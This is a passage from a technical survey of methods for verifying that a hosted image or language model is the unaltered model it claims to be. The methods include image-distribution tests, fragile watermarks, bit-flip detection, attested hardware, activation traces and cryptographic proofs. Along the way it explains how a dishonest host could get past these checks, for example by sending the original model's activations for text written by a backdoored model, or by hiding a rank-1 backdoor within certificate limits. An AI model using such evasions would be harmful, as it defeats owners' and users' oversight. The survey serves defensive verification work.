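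A seeded check therefore needs a tolerance, which the owner can set by running the intact model in every permitted configuration. For SDXL, an LPIPS threshold somewhat above 0.097 might work. Nobody has published detection rates for small weight changes at such a threshold. *PromptLA* shows seeded images from altered models but doesn't measure how often comparing images would detect the changes. For language models, *DiFR* (2025) compares a host's tokens with those a trusted copy predicts from the same seed. It separates 4-bit from unquantised models almost perfectly within 300 tokens, which suggests an image version would be worth building.

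The same seed can also produce different noise on different hardware. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, part of the documentation for its image-generation software, explains that GPUs and CPUs use different random number generators, and recommends always using the CPU's. Sending the noise itself would avoid the problem, and for a 512-by-512 image from Stable Diffusion 1.5 it is only 16,384 numbers.

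Many hosts accept neither noise nor a seed. One possible reason, suggested by the results of Conde and colleagues, is that a host that promised the same picture for the same seed would have to give up flexible batching or use only one type of graphics card. A dishonest host has another reason, since a seed makes its cheating easier to detect. A host may also list a seed setting but ignore it. A checker can test this by sending the same prompt and seed twice. If the pictures have nothing in common beyond the prompt, the seed has no effect.

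### How PromptLA compares random pictures

Without a seed, the checker has to compare distributions. *PromptLA* does this with Inception-v3, an image classifier that turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, describing its content. For one prompt, the owner collects features from the original model's pictures and from the suspect model's pictures, and fits a multivariate normal distribution to each set. Each distribution has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. For normal distributions P (original) and Q (suspect) with k features, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

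D(P‖Q) = ½ [ tr(Σ_Q⁻¹Σ_P) + (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀΣ_Q⁻¹(μ_Q − μ_P) − k + ln(det Σ_Q / det Σ_P) ].

This number is hard to interpret because two small sets of pictures from the same model also differ. Inception-v3's usual output has 2,048 features, whose covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 50 pictures can't pin those down. *PromptLA* applies a standard Bayesian correction and then compares the result with the original model's distance from itself. With P′ fitted to a second set of pictures from the original model, the relative divergence is

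β = D(P‖Q) / D(P‖P′) − 1.

Suppose two sets of images from the original model are 40 units apart, and the suspect model's set is 50 units from the first. Then β is 0.25, so the suspect's set is 25% further away than expected from chance alone. For an intact model, β should be near zero.

The value of β for an altered model depends heavily on the prompt, so *PromptLA* searches for a good prompt during the check. The owner starts with a library of 50 prompts written by GPT-4 and tests five at a time. In each round, the original and suspect models each make five new pictures for every remaining prompt. The algorithm then computes β from 5 of the accumulated pictures, from 10, and so on, so round r adds r new values for each prompt.

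From the fifth round, when each prompt has 15 values, the algorithm compares every prompt's average with the highest average. It uses a t-test for up to 30 values and a Z-test for more, and drops any prompt that scores significantly lower. Testing of the group ends when one prompt remains or after ten rounds. If the best prompt's average β reaches a threshold θ, the owner reports tampering. Otherwise, the algorithm tests the next five prompts. A model passes only if the algorithm goes through the whole library and no group's best average reaches θ.

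The significance tests assume independent values, but the values for a prompt come from overlapping sets of pictures, so the algorithm will sometimes drop a prompt on weaker evidence than the significance level α implies. This makes the search less efficient but doesn't invalidate the final comparison. α applies only to dropping prompts, so setting it to 1% doesn't limit false alarms to 1%.

### Results and cost

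The experiments covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, HunyuanDiT 1.2 and FLUX.1. The last two use Transformer denoisers. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for two settings of the algorithm.

| Model | Alteration | α = 0.01, θ = 0.25 | α = 0.05, θ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Full fine-tuning | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | First LoRA | 0.995 | 1.000 |
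| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Second LoRA | 0.945 | 0.995 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Return to version 1.4 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Larger weight noise | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Smallest weight noise | 0.732 | 0.690 |
| The other three models | Seven alterations: LoRA, weight noise and an older version | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of all 13 | | 0.969 | 0.972 |

All the errors occurred on the oldest and smallest model. *PromptLA* suggests that this is because larger models leave more of their own characteristics in their pictures. The alterations to the larger models may also have been bigger, which can't be ruled out because no common scale exists for comparing them. The results do show that a Transformer denoiser does not prevent this kind of check.

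Detection improved steadily as the noise grew. With the first setting, the AUC rose from 0.732 at a noise amplitude of 0.001 to 0.933 at 0.002 and 1.000 at 0.0035. The noise was distributed uniformly between zero and the amplitude, so it was always positive. Three quarters of its mean square therefore comes from adding the same constant to every weight, which quantisation doesn't do. The experiments didn't include quantisation, pruning or a backdoor with a secret trigger, so an owner worried about a host cutting costs would have to test quantisation and pruning separately.

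The false-alarm rates get less attention than the AUC. When the suspect was an intact Stable Diffusion 1.5, the check reported tampering in 2 of 20 runs (10%) with the first setting and 5 of 20 (25%) with the second. With so few runs, the true rates could be well above or below these. The second setting's higher threshold should by itself reduce false alarms, but this setting also drops prompts on weaker evidence, so its estimates may rest on fewer pictures.

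Passing an intact model also takes a long time, and an honest host would face this delay at every check. The check used an average of 1,645 pictures with the first setting and 1,410 with the second, compared with about 130 to detect the first LoRA. Generating 1,645 pictures takes 2.3 hours at 5 seconds each and would take 27 hours at FLUX.1's 60 seconds each.

These counts probably cover only the suspect model. The shortest possible search takes 125 pictures from the suspect (five rounds of five pictures for each of five prompts), and the easiest case in the experiments averaged 126. The owner also has to make two sets of pictures with the original model, but can store and reuse them.

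Choosing prompts at random and making 50 pictures for each detected obvious changes with fewer pictures, needing 52 for the first LoRA. But it wrongly flagged the intact model in 58% of runs at the lower threshold and 35% at the higher one. The search is therefore useful, but much of it could happen before the check. An owner could alter their own copy in several ways, find the prompts whose pictures change most, and try those first. One prompt, "Lion", worked well for most of the alterations of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

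*PromptLA* tolerated cropping and JPEG compression at 85% quality, which image hosts often apply. But the experiments didn't vary the intact model's sampler, and the check compares whole distributions, so a new guidance scale could easily look like tampering. Small differences from batching matter less here than in a seeded check, because Conde and colleagues found that batching usually produced a different but equally valid picture.

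### Training a classifier on the pictures

A trained classifier can decide from far fewer pictures. In *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*, Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026) trained one to tell SDXL and nine of its fine-tuned versions apart. It identified the right model from a single picture 99.03% of the time for familiar kinds of prompt and 88.55% of the time for unfamiliar ones. The pictures contain traces of fine-tuning that remain after JPEG compression.

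The classifier has weaknesses as an integrity check. On unfamiliar prompts, it attributed 8.5% of the original SDXL's pictures to another model, so a checker would need to combine results from several pictures before raising an alarm. It was also trained on about 9,600 pictures from each version, but an owner seldom has examples of the alteration a host will make. In *PromptLA*'s comparison, classifiers trained on one alteration often failed on others, sometimes with an AUC of zero. Such classifiers are useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular fine-tuned version. Visual style alone was enough for 87.59% accuracy on familiar prompts, so a subtler change than a switch to anime could be much harder to recognise.

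### Prompts on the border between two subjects

Boundary methods for classifiers have an equivalent in text-to-image models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, blended the text vectors for "corgi" and "bagel" in different proportions. Each model had a range of mixtures in which it sometimes drew a dog and sometimes a bagel. The bagel's share in this range was between 50% and 65% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and between 60% and 75% for Dreamlike Photoreal, a fine-tuned relative.

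Their method, BPO, looks for a prompt in this unstable zone. It adds eight tokens to an ordinary prompt and changes them until the picture's subject changes, which gives two similar prompts on either side of the border. It then repeatedly halves the distance between their text vectors to find a point very close to the border, and searches for real tokens whose vector is near that point. The checker sends the finished prompt ten times and asks a vision-language model what share r of the pictures no longer show the original subject. The score is

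C = |2r − 1|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when all ten pictures agree. A suspect passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner recorded.

BPO identified the claimed model with an average accuracy of 96%, compared with 60% for an earlier method, TVN. It also uses only ten pictures, far fewer than *PromptLA*. But the passing rule can reject intact models. Suppose the true chance of each subject is 50% and the owner recorded an even split, so C = 0. The intact model will pass only if it produces another five-to-five split, which happens 24.6% of the time. If the owner recorded a six-to-four split, the intact model will pass 65.6% of the time.

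This problem doesn't show up in the experiments. Zhao and colleagues report that the genuine model always passed, but their accuracy and precision figures imply only one genuine case for each model. An owner would do better to estimate r from a few hundred pictures in advance and test whether the host's ten are consistent with that estimate. With ten pictures, this test can detect only a large shift, such as from an even split to all dogs, so it is better suited to the model substitutions they tested than to small changes to the weights.

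### A trigger that produces a watermark picture

All the checks so far use behaviour that the model already has. The owner can also train in a special response. Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, did this for networks that take a picture and return a picture. The network learns to reproduce ordinary pictures, but when a small purple square appears in the top left corner, it has to return a solid green picture. The training loss is

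L = MSE(x, x̂) + α · MSE(w, x̂_w),

where x is an ordinary picture, x̂ is the network's reproduction of it, w is the green watermark picture, x̂_w is the output for a picture with the trigger, and MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels. Here α sets the weight of the watermark, and 0.2 was enough.

They measured the match between the output and the green picture by normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated pictures. A network passes the check if it scores above 0.95. They trained seven networks on each of three sets of pictures, and all 21 combinations scored at least 0.998 before tampering. After they fine-tuned each network for one or five passes through the data, or trained it on a different trigger and watermark, every score fell below 0.55, and most were close to zero. Purple squares in other places and squares of other colours didn't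 produce the green picture.

The results depended on the choice of watermark. When the response was a coloured patch instead of a full green picture, scores after tampering were as high as 0.88, perhaps because the rest of the picture still matched. When the response was a photograph of a flower, four of the seven networks couldn't reproduce it well enough to pass even before tampering.

The results don't show that the mark is sensitive to small changes. One pass through 40,000 or 50,000 pictures is a lot of training, and Robinette and colleagues didn't test quantisation, pruning or small edits. The loss rewards the right response but has no term that makes that response fragile. They compared their mark with two robust watermarks, which survived all the tampering, but that doesn't show how small a change would break their own. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the trigger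 could alter the network and train the response back in.

An owner of such a network might not need a trigger. These networks add no randomness, and each output has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. The owner could record the outputs for a few ordinary pictures and later check for differences larger than rounding error. That would probably reveal much smaller changes than waiting for a green picture to fall below 0.95. A trained trigger becomes useful when the outputs are random or the host compresses them heavily.

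### From a purple square to a text prompt

The seven networks include a U-Net, like the denoiser in Stable Diffusion, but this one runs only once, without a prompt or random noise, and returns a finished picture. Stable Diffusion's image decoder is closer to the tested U-Net, since it also runs once without randomness, but a customer can't send input directly to it. Robinette and colleagues list diffusion models among the intended systems but tested none.

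In a text-to-image service, the trigger would usually have to be a phrase, because the host accepts only text. The owner could add a second term to the normal training objective that trains the denoiser to predict the noise in noisy copies of a watermark picture whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase. The model should then draw roughly the same watermark from any starting noise, so the checker could recognise it without a seed. Ownership watermarks already use secret trigger prompts in this way, according to *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

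If the host lets the checker control the sampling, the trigger doesn't have to be text. In *Dynamic watermarks in images generated by diffusion models* (2025), the model produces a QR code when the owner feeds a secret key into the sampling. This watermark is also meant for proving ownership.

An ownership trigger would need extra training to become fragile. The owner could make slightly altered copies of the model and adjust the original so that it draws the watermark but the copies don't. Nobody seems to have tried this on a diffusion model. It would also be hard to detect kinds of changes that the owner didn't include in training, such as a LoRA for an unrelated subject that barely affects the response to the trigger phrase.

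### Which part of the pipeline a mark protects

A mark in one component can stay intact when a host changes another. *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Stable Signature, an ownership watermark that sits mainly in the decoder and adds an invisible signature to every picture. A host could fine-tune the denoiser to produce forbidden content, keep the decoder, and still return pictures with a valid signature. *VIDSTAMP* (2025) trains the decoder of a video model to hide 768 bits in each video. It finds edited frames with over 95% accuracy, but a video from an altered denoiser would probably still carry the mark.

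AquaLoRA and SleeperMark, which *CSGuard* (2026) classes as model-based watermarks, use low-rank adaptation to put the mark in the denoiser. A mark there is better placed to detect fine-tuning, since most fine-tuning changes the denoiser. Both marks are robust, so a fragile version would need different training. A fragile version would still not detect a change to the text encoder that redirected an innocent word to a harmful subject.

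Tree-Ring puts its pattern in the starting noise and does not change the weights. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) points out that anyone who holds the model can change the starting noise and avoid the mark. A host could also put the pattern into the starting noise of a different model, which is a further problem for an integrity check.

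A recorded response to a fixed noise vector covers much more, because a change in the text encoder, denoiser, sampler or decoder can alter the image. FingerInv, an ownership method that Huang and colleagues tested, finds a noise vector from which the original model generates a QR code. The code visibly deteriorated when they altered the model strongly. This is a drawback for proving ownership, but a fragile check could use it by comparing exact pixels instead of checking whether the code is still recognisable. The method requires control of the denoising process, which an ordinary hosted service doesn't offer.

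| Carrier | Text encoder | Denoiser | Decoder | Sampler | Needed from the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in the denoiser | No | Yes | No | Slightly | Weights or pictures, depending on the mark |
| Mark in the decoder | No | No | Yes | No | Pictures |
| Response to fixed noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Control of the noise and settings |
| Trained trigger phrase | Yes | Yes | Only large changes | Partly | Pictures |
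| Distribution of image features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many pictures |

"Yes" means that a change to the component can affect the check, though the check may still miss some changes. When the weights are readable, hashing each network separately is simpler and covers all three.

### Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

Ownership fingerprints are easy to mistake for integrity checks because the two often use the same kinds of query. Huang and colleagues look for prompts for which a model draws nearly the same picture from any starting noise. These are often captions of training pictures that the model has memorised. The owner picks four such prompts, requests four pictures for each from the suspect model, and measures how similar the pictures are. If they are far more alike than pictures from ordinary prompts, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, the suspect model probably descends from the owner's.

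The test uses only sixteen pictures, but it is designed to pass altered models, so a host that had quantised or retrained the model would still pass. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the p-value was about 9 × 10⁻²¹ before any changes and 2 × 10⁻²⁰ after 4-bit quantisation. Pruning 30% of the weights raised it to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a fine-tuned version called Deliberate still passed with 7 × 10⁻⁸. *Cert-LAS* goes further and aims for a provable guarantee that its ownership mark survives.

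The fingerprint's pictures hardly vary, which a fragile check needs because it makes a small shift easier to notice. The self-distance D(P‖P′) in *PromptLA*'s formula should therefore be small. But the memorised prompts barely react to changes in the weights. BPO's prompts may react strongly, but their pictures vary as much as possible. A good sensitive prompt would combine steady pictures with a strong reaction to tampering, and RESF selects for the same combination in language models. *PromptLA* favours such prompts because β compares the shift with the normal variation, but it can only choose from a prepared list.

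### Looking for a hidden LoRA

A LoRA adapter can be hard to find with a general list of prompts because it may affect only one subject. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, explain this with the adapter's singular value decomposition. If the adapter adds ΔW to a weight matrix, and z is the vector entering the layer, the squared size of the adapter's effect is

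‖ΔWz‖² = Σ σⱼ² (vⱼ · z)²,

where the vectors vⱼ are the input directions that the adapter reacts to and each σⱼ gives the strength of the reaction. An input at right angles to all of them passes through as if the adapter weren't there. The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 768 entries, so a rank-8 adapter on a matrix that reads them reacts to at most 8 of 768 directions. A random vector would have only about 1% of its squared length in those directions, though real prompts aren't random.

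Their method finds what an uploaded adapter was made to draw. It first searches, without making any pictures, for prompts whose vectors line up with the adapter's strongest directions. It then makes pictures for the best candidates with and without the adapter, and keeps the prompts for which the adapter's pictures are consistent with one another and clearly different from the base model's. Sites that share adapters could use this to check uploads. They have reason to, since one study that Qiu and colleagues cite found that 15.27% of 221,304 files on CivitAI had flags for targeting real people.

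The search needs the adapter file, so it can't examine a hosted service directly. An owner can still use it to build a better prompt library. They could collect public adapters for the kinds of misuse they want to forbid, find the prompts that each one reacts to, and include those prompts in the checks. *PromptLA* lists celebrity faces, violence and false information as examples of misuse, and a library with no prompts about people would be a poor way to find an adapter for a celebrity's face.

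## Checking the weights that are actually running

Checking a diffusion model through its images can take hours because the checker sees only the end result. Signed hashes are quick and exact, but they cover only the file on disk. A host can store the signed file and load another, and a fault or an attack can change the weights in memory after the right file loads. Checking the running weights therefore requires some help from the host, which can test its own memory, use hardware that reports what was loaded, release traces of the computation, or supply a mathematical proof with each answer.

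### Changed bits in memory

Radiation, ageing hardware or an attacker can flip single bits of the weights in memory. Random flips usually do little harm, but well-chosen ones can ruin a model. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) found that ten such flips cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%. Their defence checks the weights whenever the processor fetches them from main memory.

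The classifier, ResNet-18, stored its weights as whole numbers from −128 to 127, and 91% of the damaging flips hit a weight's top bit, which changes its value by 128. The defence adds up a group of weights to get a sum M and compares two bits of it with stored copies:

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2.

One flipped top bit always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions would cancel out, so a secret key determines whether each weight is added or subtracted, and each group mixes weights from distant parts of the layer. This prevents an attacker from reliably picking flips that cancel.

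The check found 9.6 of 10 flips on average and, in a simulation, added less than 1% to the running time. The stored bits took 5.6 KB, small enough for protected memory on the chip. When a group fails the check, the defence sets all its weights to zero, which works because most weights are already close to zero. After ten flips, zeroing the weights brought ResNet-18 back to 66.3% accuracy with groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512.

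At 512 weights per group, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 3.4 MB of stored bits. The number format is a bigger obstacle. In bfloat16, the most dangerous bit is in the exponent, so summing the weights' values would no longer work, and the check would have to sum their raw bit patterns instead.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the whole language model at once rather than one group of weights at a time. It runs a fixed test input through the model, generates one token, and compares the final layer's output with a stored reference. Any difference means something has changed. An error in an early layer usually reaches the final output because each block's output feeds into the next. The reference is a fragile model watermark in the broad sense, carried by the model's internal values.

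They flipped 500,000 random single bits in each of ten models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Longer test inputs detected more flips but took more time. The added time below is relative to generating answers of up to 200 tokens, with a test after each one.

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8.1–47.6% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 65.8–96.7% | 0.5–0.9% |
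| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

Detection ever exceeded 99% for only two of the ten models. Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits and did not meaningfully change the models' perplexity. With several flips at once, detection came close to 100%. The test also caught every published attack tried on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These attacks flipped between 5 and 25 bits.

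An exact comparison requires the arithmetic to give the same result every time. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that the test can share a batch with users' requests, but rounding can vary with the batch. An operator would have to run the test input separately or use a deterministic serving mode to avoid false alarms.

After an alarm, LM-Fix first clears the cache and repeats the test, in case the error was only in the cache. If the mismatch remains, it compares each layer's output with a reference to find the damaged layer. Wrong entries in that output give one coordinate of the damaged weights, and a second test with the weight matrix rotated by 90 degrees gives the other. LM-Fix then solves for the missing values. For example, if a stored output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and only w₂ is damaged, LM-Fix can calculate w₂ from the other numbers. It treats the weights' bits as whole numbers, so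 rounding can't affect the result. This method can restore up to 50 weights per layer and is over 100 times faster than reloading the model, but the extra data takes up 1.9 to 5% of the model's memory.

In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) object that a single fixed input may leave some weights unused. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the input may not activate every expert. An operator could reduce this problem by rotating among several secret test inputs.

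Their own method locates damage after something has gone wrong. If a clean copy is available, the method runs the same text through the clean and damaged models and compares the hidden states after each block. The first block where they differ by more than normal numerical variation contains the fault. The method then narrows the search to that block's attention or feed-forward part, and finally to single weights and bits. An operator who had stored a hash of every tensor could find the damaged tensor without a clean copy, but would have to read the whole model.

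When no clean copy is available, the method relies on the way each Transformer block adds its result F(h) to its input h. It replaces this sum with h + αF(h), tries values of α from 0.6 to 1.4, and measures how much the model's errors change. A damaged block stands out because the model gets much worse when α rises and better when α falls. The method found the damaged block in all eight single-fault tests on two Llama models. Switching off that block raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the fault. But Karamat and colleagues had chosen flips that did severe damage, so the method would probably miss a backdoor that left ordinary answers unchanged.

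These defences suit a phone or car manufacturer, or a host worried about its own machines. They don't help a customer who distrusts the host, because a dishonest host could skip the test and report a pass.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs that hash, called a measurement, with a key that the manufacturer built in. The program can also hash the weights as it loads them and add that hash to the signed report. A customer checks the signature, compares both hashes with published values, and then sends prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area.

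NVIDIA offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown when serving Llama-3-8B on one H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it fell by 15.4%, and the first token took 9 to 16% longer to arrive. Hosts normally serve many requests at once, so the 2.9% drop is more relevant to their costs.

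This method works for closed models, since the owner can publish a hash without publishing the weights. It also avoids the problem of random answers, because the customer doesn't have to judge the output. But the customer has to trust the chip maker, and someone has to inspect the serving program, because a correct hash of a program written to deceive proves very little. Cai and colleagues therefore want the serving software to be open source, and they name adoption by hosts as the main obstacle.

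Even then, the measurement describes the model only at loading time, so it doesn't reveal a bit that flips later. A careful host would add a memory check to catch this. A host could also attest one machine and send most customers to another. Customers can prevent this by checking the report on every connection instead of once a year.

Attested hardware could also help verify quantised files. Liu and Tsai describe it as a way to sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. With such a statement, a third party could show that a 4-bit file came from the developer's signed weights, even when nobody else can reproduce the file exactly.

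### Traces of the computation

A host without special hardware can record some of the model's internal values while the model generates an answer. A verifier with its own copy of the same weights then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the verifier can process all the tokens in one pass.

The full hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B is 8,192 bytes per token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) reduces this to about 8 bytes. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest entries of the last hidden state, which rounding disturbs less than small ones, finds the polynomial that passes through their positions and values, and sends its coefficients. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own 128 largest entries and compares the results with its own values. If more than 38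 values have the wrong exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average, the verifier rejects the answer.

An intact model never had more than 28 wrong exponents, even when the host and the verifier used different graphics cards or attention implementations, while a different model had at least 125. Hidden system prompts were also easy to detect. An instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 wrong exponents. For Llama-2-13B, recording took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds.

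Ong and colleagues report no errors of either kind, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the same measurements, so the rates on new hardware could be higher. They also acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect, and that 8-bit floating-point arithmetic differs from bfloat16 by only a small margin. These are two of the changes an owner is most likely to care about.

*DiFR* introduces a more sensitive activation check. Both sides multiply the hidden state by the same random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving distances, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. The check separated 4-bit from unquantised models almost perfectly with two tokens of output. In a harder test, with 8-bit storage of the attention keys and values and different graphics cards on each side, it needed 7.25 bytes per token,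 compared with 32 for the method of Ong and colleagues.

Activation checks have a more basic weakness. They show that the right model has processed the text, but another model may have written it. A tamperer could write an answer with a backdoored model, run the finished text through the original, and send the original's values. According to *DiFR*, a host that did this to save money would lose the savings, because it would still have to run the correct model. But the paper also puts the throughput of a single pass over finished text at three to five times that of writing it, so a host that wrote answers with a much smaller model could still save money.

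Checking the choice of tokens closes this loophole. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each token's score ℓᵢ and taking the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed for the noise, it can repeat the choice and measure

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₕ + T·gₕ),

where v is the token the verifier would have chosen and h is the host's token. When the two agree, as they did for over 98% of tokens from an intact model, δ is zero. An altered model gives larger values more often, though it can take thousands of tokens to detect a small change. At temperature zero the noise disappears, so anyone with the weights can run this check on an ordinary host without a seed.

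Someone still has to rerun the model, and *VeriLLM* (2025) criticises the method of Ong and colleagues for relying on a trusted party to do this. The objection is fair for a closed model, but users of an open-weight model can run the check themselves if they have suitable hardware. *TAO* (2025) reduces the work by checking only disputed results. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and a coordinator tests whether rounding could explain the difference. Where the theoretical limit on rounding error is too loose, a committee votes using measured errors. The losing side pays a penalty. This process takes little computation as long as somebody checks often enough to make cheating risky.

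### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check an answer without rerunning the model or trusting a chip maker. The host first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the host sends a proof that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

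Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a host says that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. A verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. Modern proof systems use a similar random test on committed numbers, so the verifier never sees the matrices. Steps such as softmax are harder to handle. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

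Proving has become much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The last column gives the resulting time for 1,000 tokens.

| System | Model | Time per parameter and token | Time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 ps | About 390 seconds |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 ps | About 15–24 seconds |
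| FlashProve (2026) | A large mixture-of-experts model | 0.56 ps per active parameter | Depends on the active parameters |

Part of the improvement comes from a newer graphics card. *Sable* also proves less than the other two because it doesn't yet hide the weights, though that hardly matters for an open-weight model.

Older estimates make these proofs look far less practical. *DiFR* reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B. The rate in *Sable* implies that this pass covered about 2,000 tokens, but both *DiFR* and Ong and colleagues treat 803 seconds as the time needed to prove a single token.

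Checking a proof is quick. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work, and it verifies a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), designed for commercial services, checks a sample of the matrix multiplications against weights that the owner committed to when publishing the model.

A host can sign all its answers and then be required to prove only those the customer picks at random. It won't be able to prove answers that came from an altered model. If it uses one for 20% of requests, the chance that 21 random picks miss all the altered answers is 0.8²¹, or about 0.9%. At the rates in *Sable*, proving 21 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a 32-billion-parameter model would take five to nine minutes. Detecting the same mixture by comparing distributions of text would take many more queries.

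*Sable* fixes every rounding step, so the host must use the same arithmetic when it serves customers, which rules out many of the fastest programs. A proof that leaves out the random choice of tokens has the same loophole as an activation check. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) defines faithful inference only relative to the committed weights, so the customer also needs to know that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. Anyone can recompute the commitment for an open-weight model, but the owner of a closed model has to sign it.

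### Certificates for permitted fine-tuning

An owner may allow a host to fine-tune a model within limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes proofs that the changed weights W* differ from the original weights W₀ only in a permitted way. The proofs do not reveal W*. The verifier sets a limit on the difference Δ = W* − W₀ for each weight matrix.

- A rank limit requires Δ to be a sum of at most r products of a column and a row, which is the form of a LoRA update. The prover turns the matrices into polynomials, and the verifier checks the sum at one random point.
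- A sparsity limit allows at most k weights to change. The prover commits to a list of changes, and random sums over all the weights reveal any change that isn't on the list.
- A norm limit requires ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to be at most ε. The prover adds up the changes with random plus and minus signs, and proves that each of these totals z is below a threshold.

Shang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, after LoRA fine-tuning of rank 8. The proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the changes. It took 6.2 minutes to make on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. Based on their time for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it would take about 3.3 hours on one core to make rank proofs for a 7-billion-parameter model. These times are only a rough guide, because the prototype simulates part of the cryptography.

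Merging a LoRA update into 16-bit weights rounds every entry, and the rounding errors aren't low-rank. An exact check of the rank limit would therefore reject a legitimate update. To avoid this, the host should keep the adapter separate or prove the update before rounding.

The norm limit is looser than Shang and colleagues suggest. With the 40 random totals and the 0.5% error rate used in the tests, the formula gives a threshold of 4.4ε. If someone changes a single weight by 4ε, every total is 4ε or −4ε, so the change always passes. A change of norm 1.5ε spread over many weights would fail only about 13% of the time, yet Shang and colleagues report that 498 of 500 such changes failed. Their proof uses an upper limit on the chance of a large total as a lower limit. Limiting the average of z² would be stricter, because that average estimates ‖Δ‖² directly.

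Shang and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct certificate limits only the weights, not the behaviour. A rank limit rules out full fine-tuning passed off as a small LoRA, and a sparsity limit rules out quantisation, which changes almost every weight. But a backdoor can fit within any of the three limits.

Like any low-rank adapter, a rank-1 update uvᵀ affects only certain inputs. It adds a multiple of u to the layer's output when the input has a component along v. This makes it well suited to a backdoor, with v as the trigger and u as the response. Limiting the number of changed weights gives no better protection, since the single bit flip that cut Llama's accuracy from 61% to 3.2% changed only one weight.

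A norm limit helps only if it is tight. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and weights of about 0.02, quantisation that changes each weight by about 0.002 produces a total change with a norm of 0.002 × 4,096, or about 8.2. A limit that allows this would also let someone replace about 20 rows with unrelated ones with the same norm.

An owner can make a certificate more useful by combining limits and by requiring every matrix that fine-tuning shouldn't touch to stay unchanged. The owner still needs to test the changed model's behaviour. The certificate covers only a committed set of weights, so showing that the host is running those weights requires attested hardware or a proof of inference.

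### What each method needs from the host

| Method | What the host must do | Whom or what the checker must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory check | Run the check on its own machines | The operator | 1.0–7.7% more time for LM-Fix with a 200-token input |
| Attested hardware | Use suitable processors and let others inspect the serving program | The chip maker | 2.9–15.4% lower throughput |
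| Activation commitment | Record and send values with each answer | Whoever reruns the model | About 8 bytes per token, and one pass through the model |
| Proof of inference | Commit to the weights, use fixed arithmetic and make proofs | The cryptography, and the source of the commitment | About 15–24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model |
| Watermark inside the weights | Let the checker read the weights | The host, to show the copy that is running | Small changes to the weights |
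| Recorded answers to sensitive inputs | Answer queries as usual | Whoever recorded the answers | A search for inputs, and some queries |

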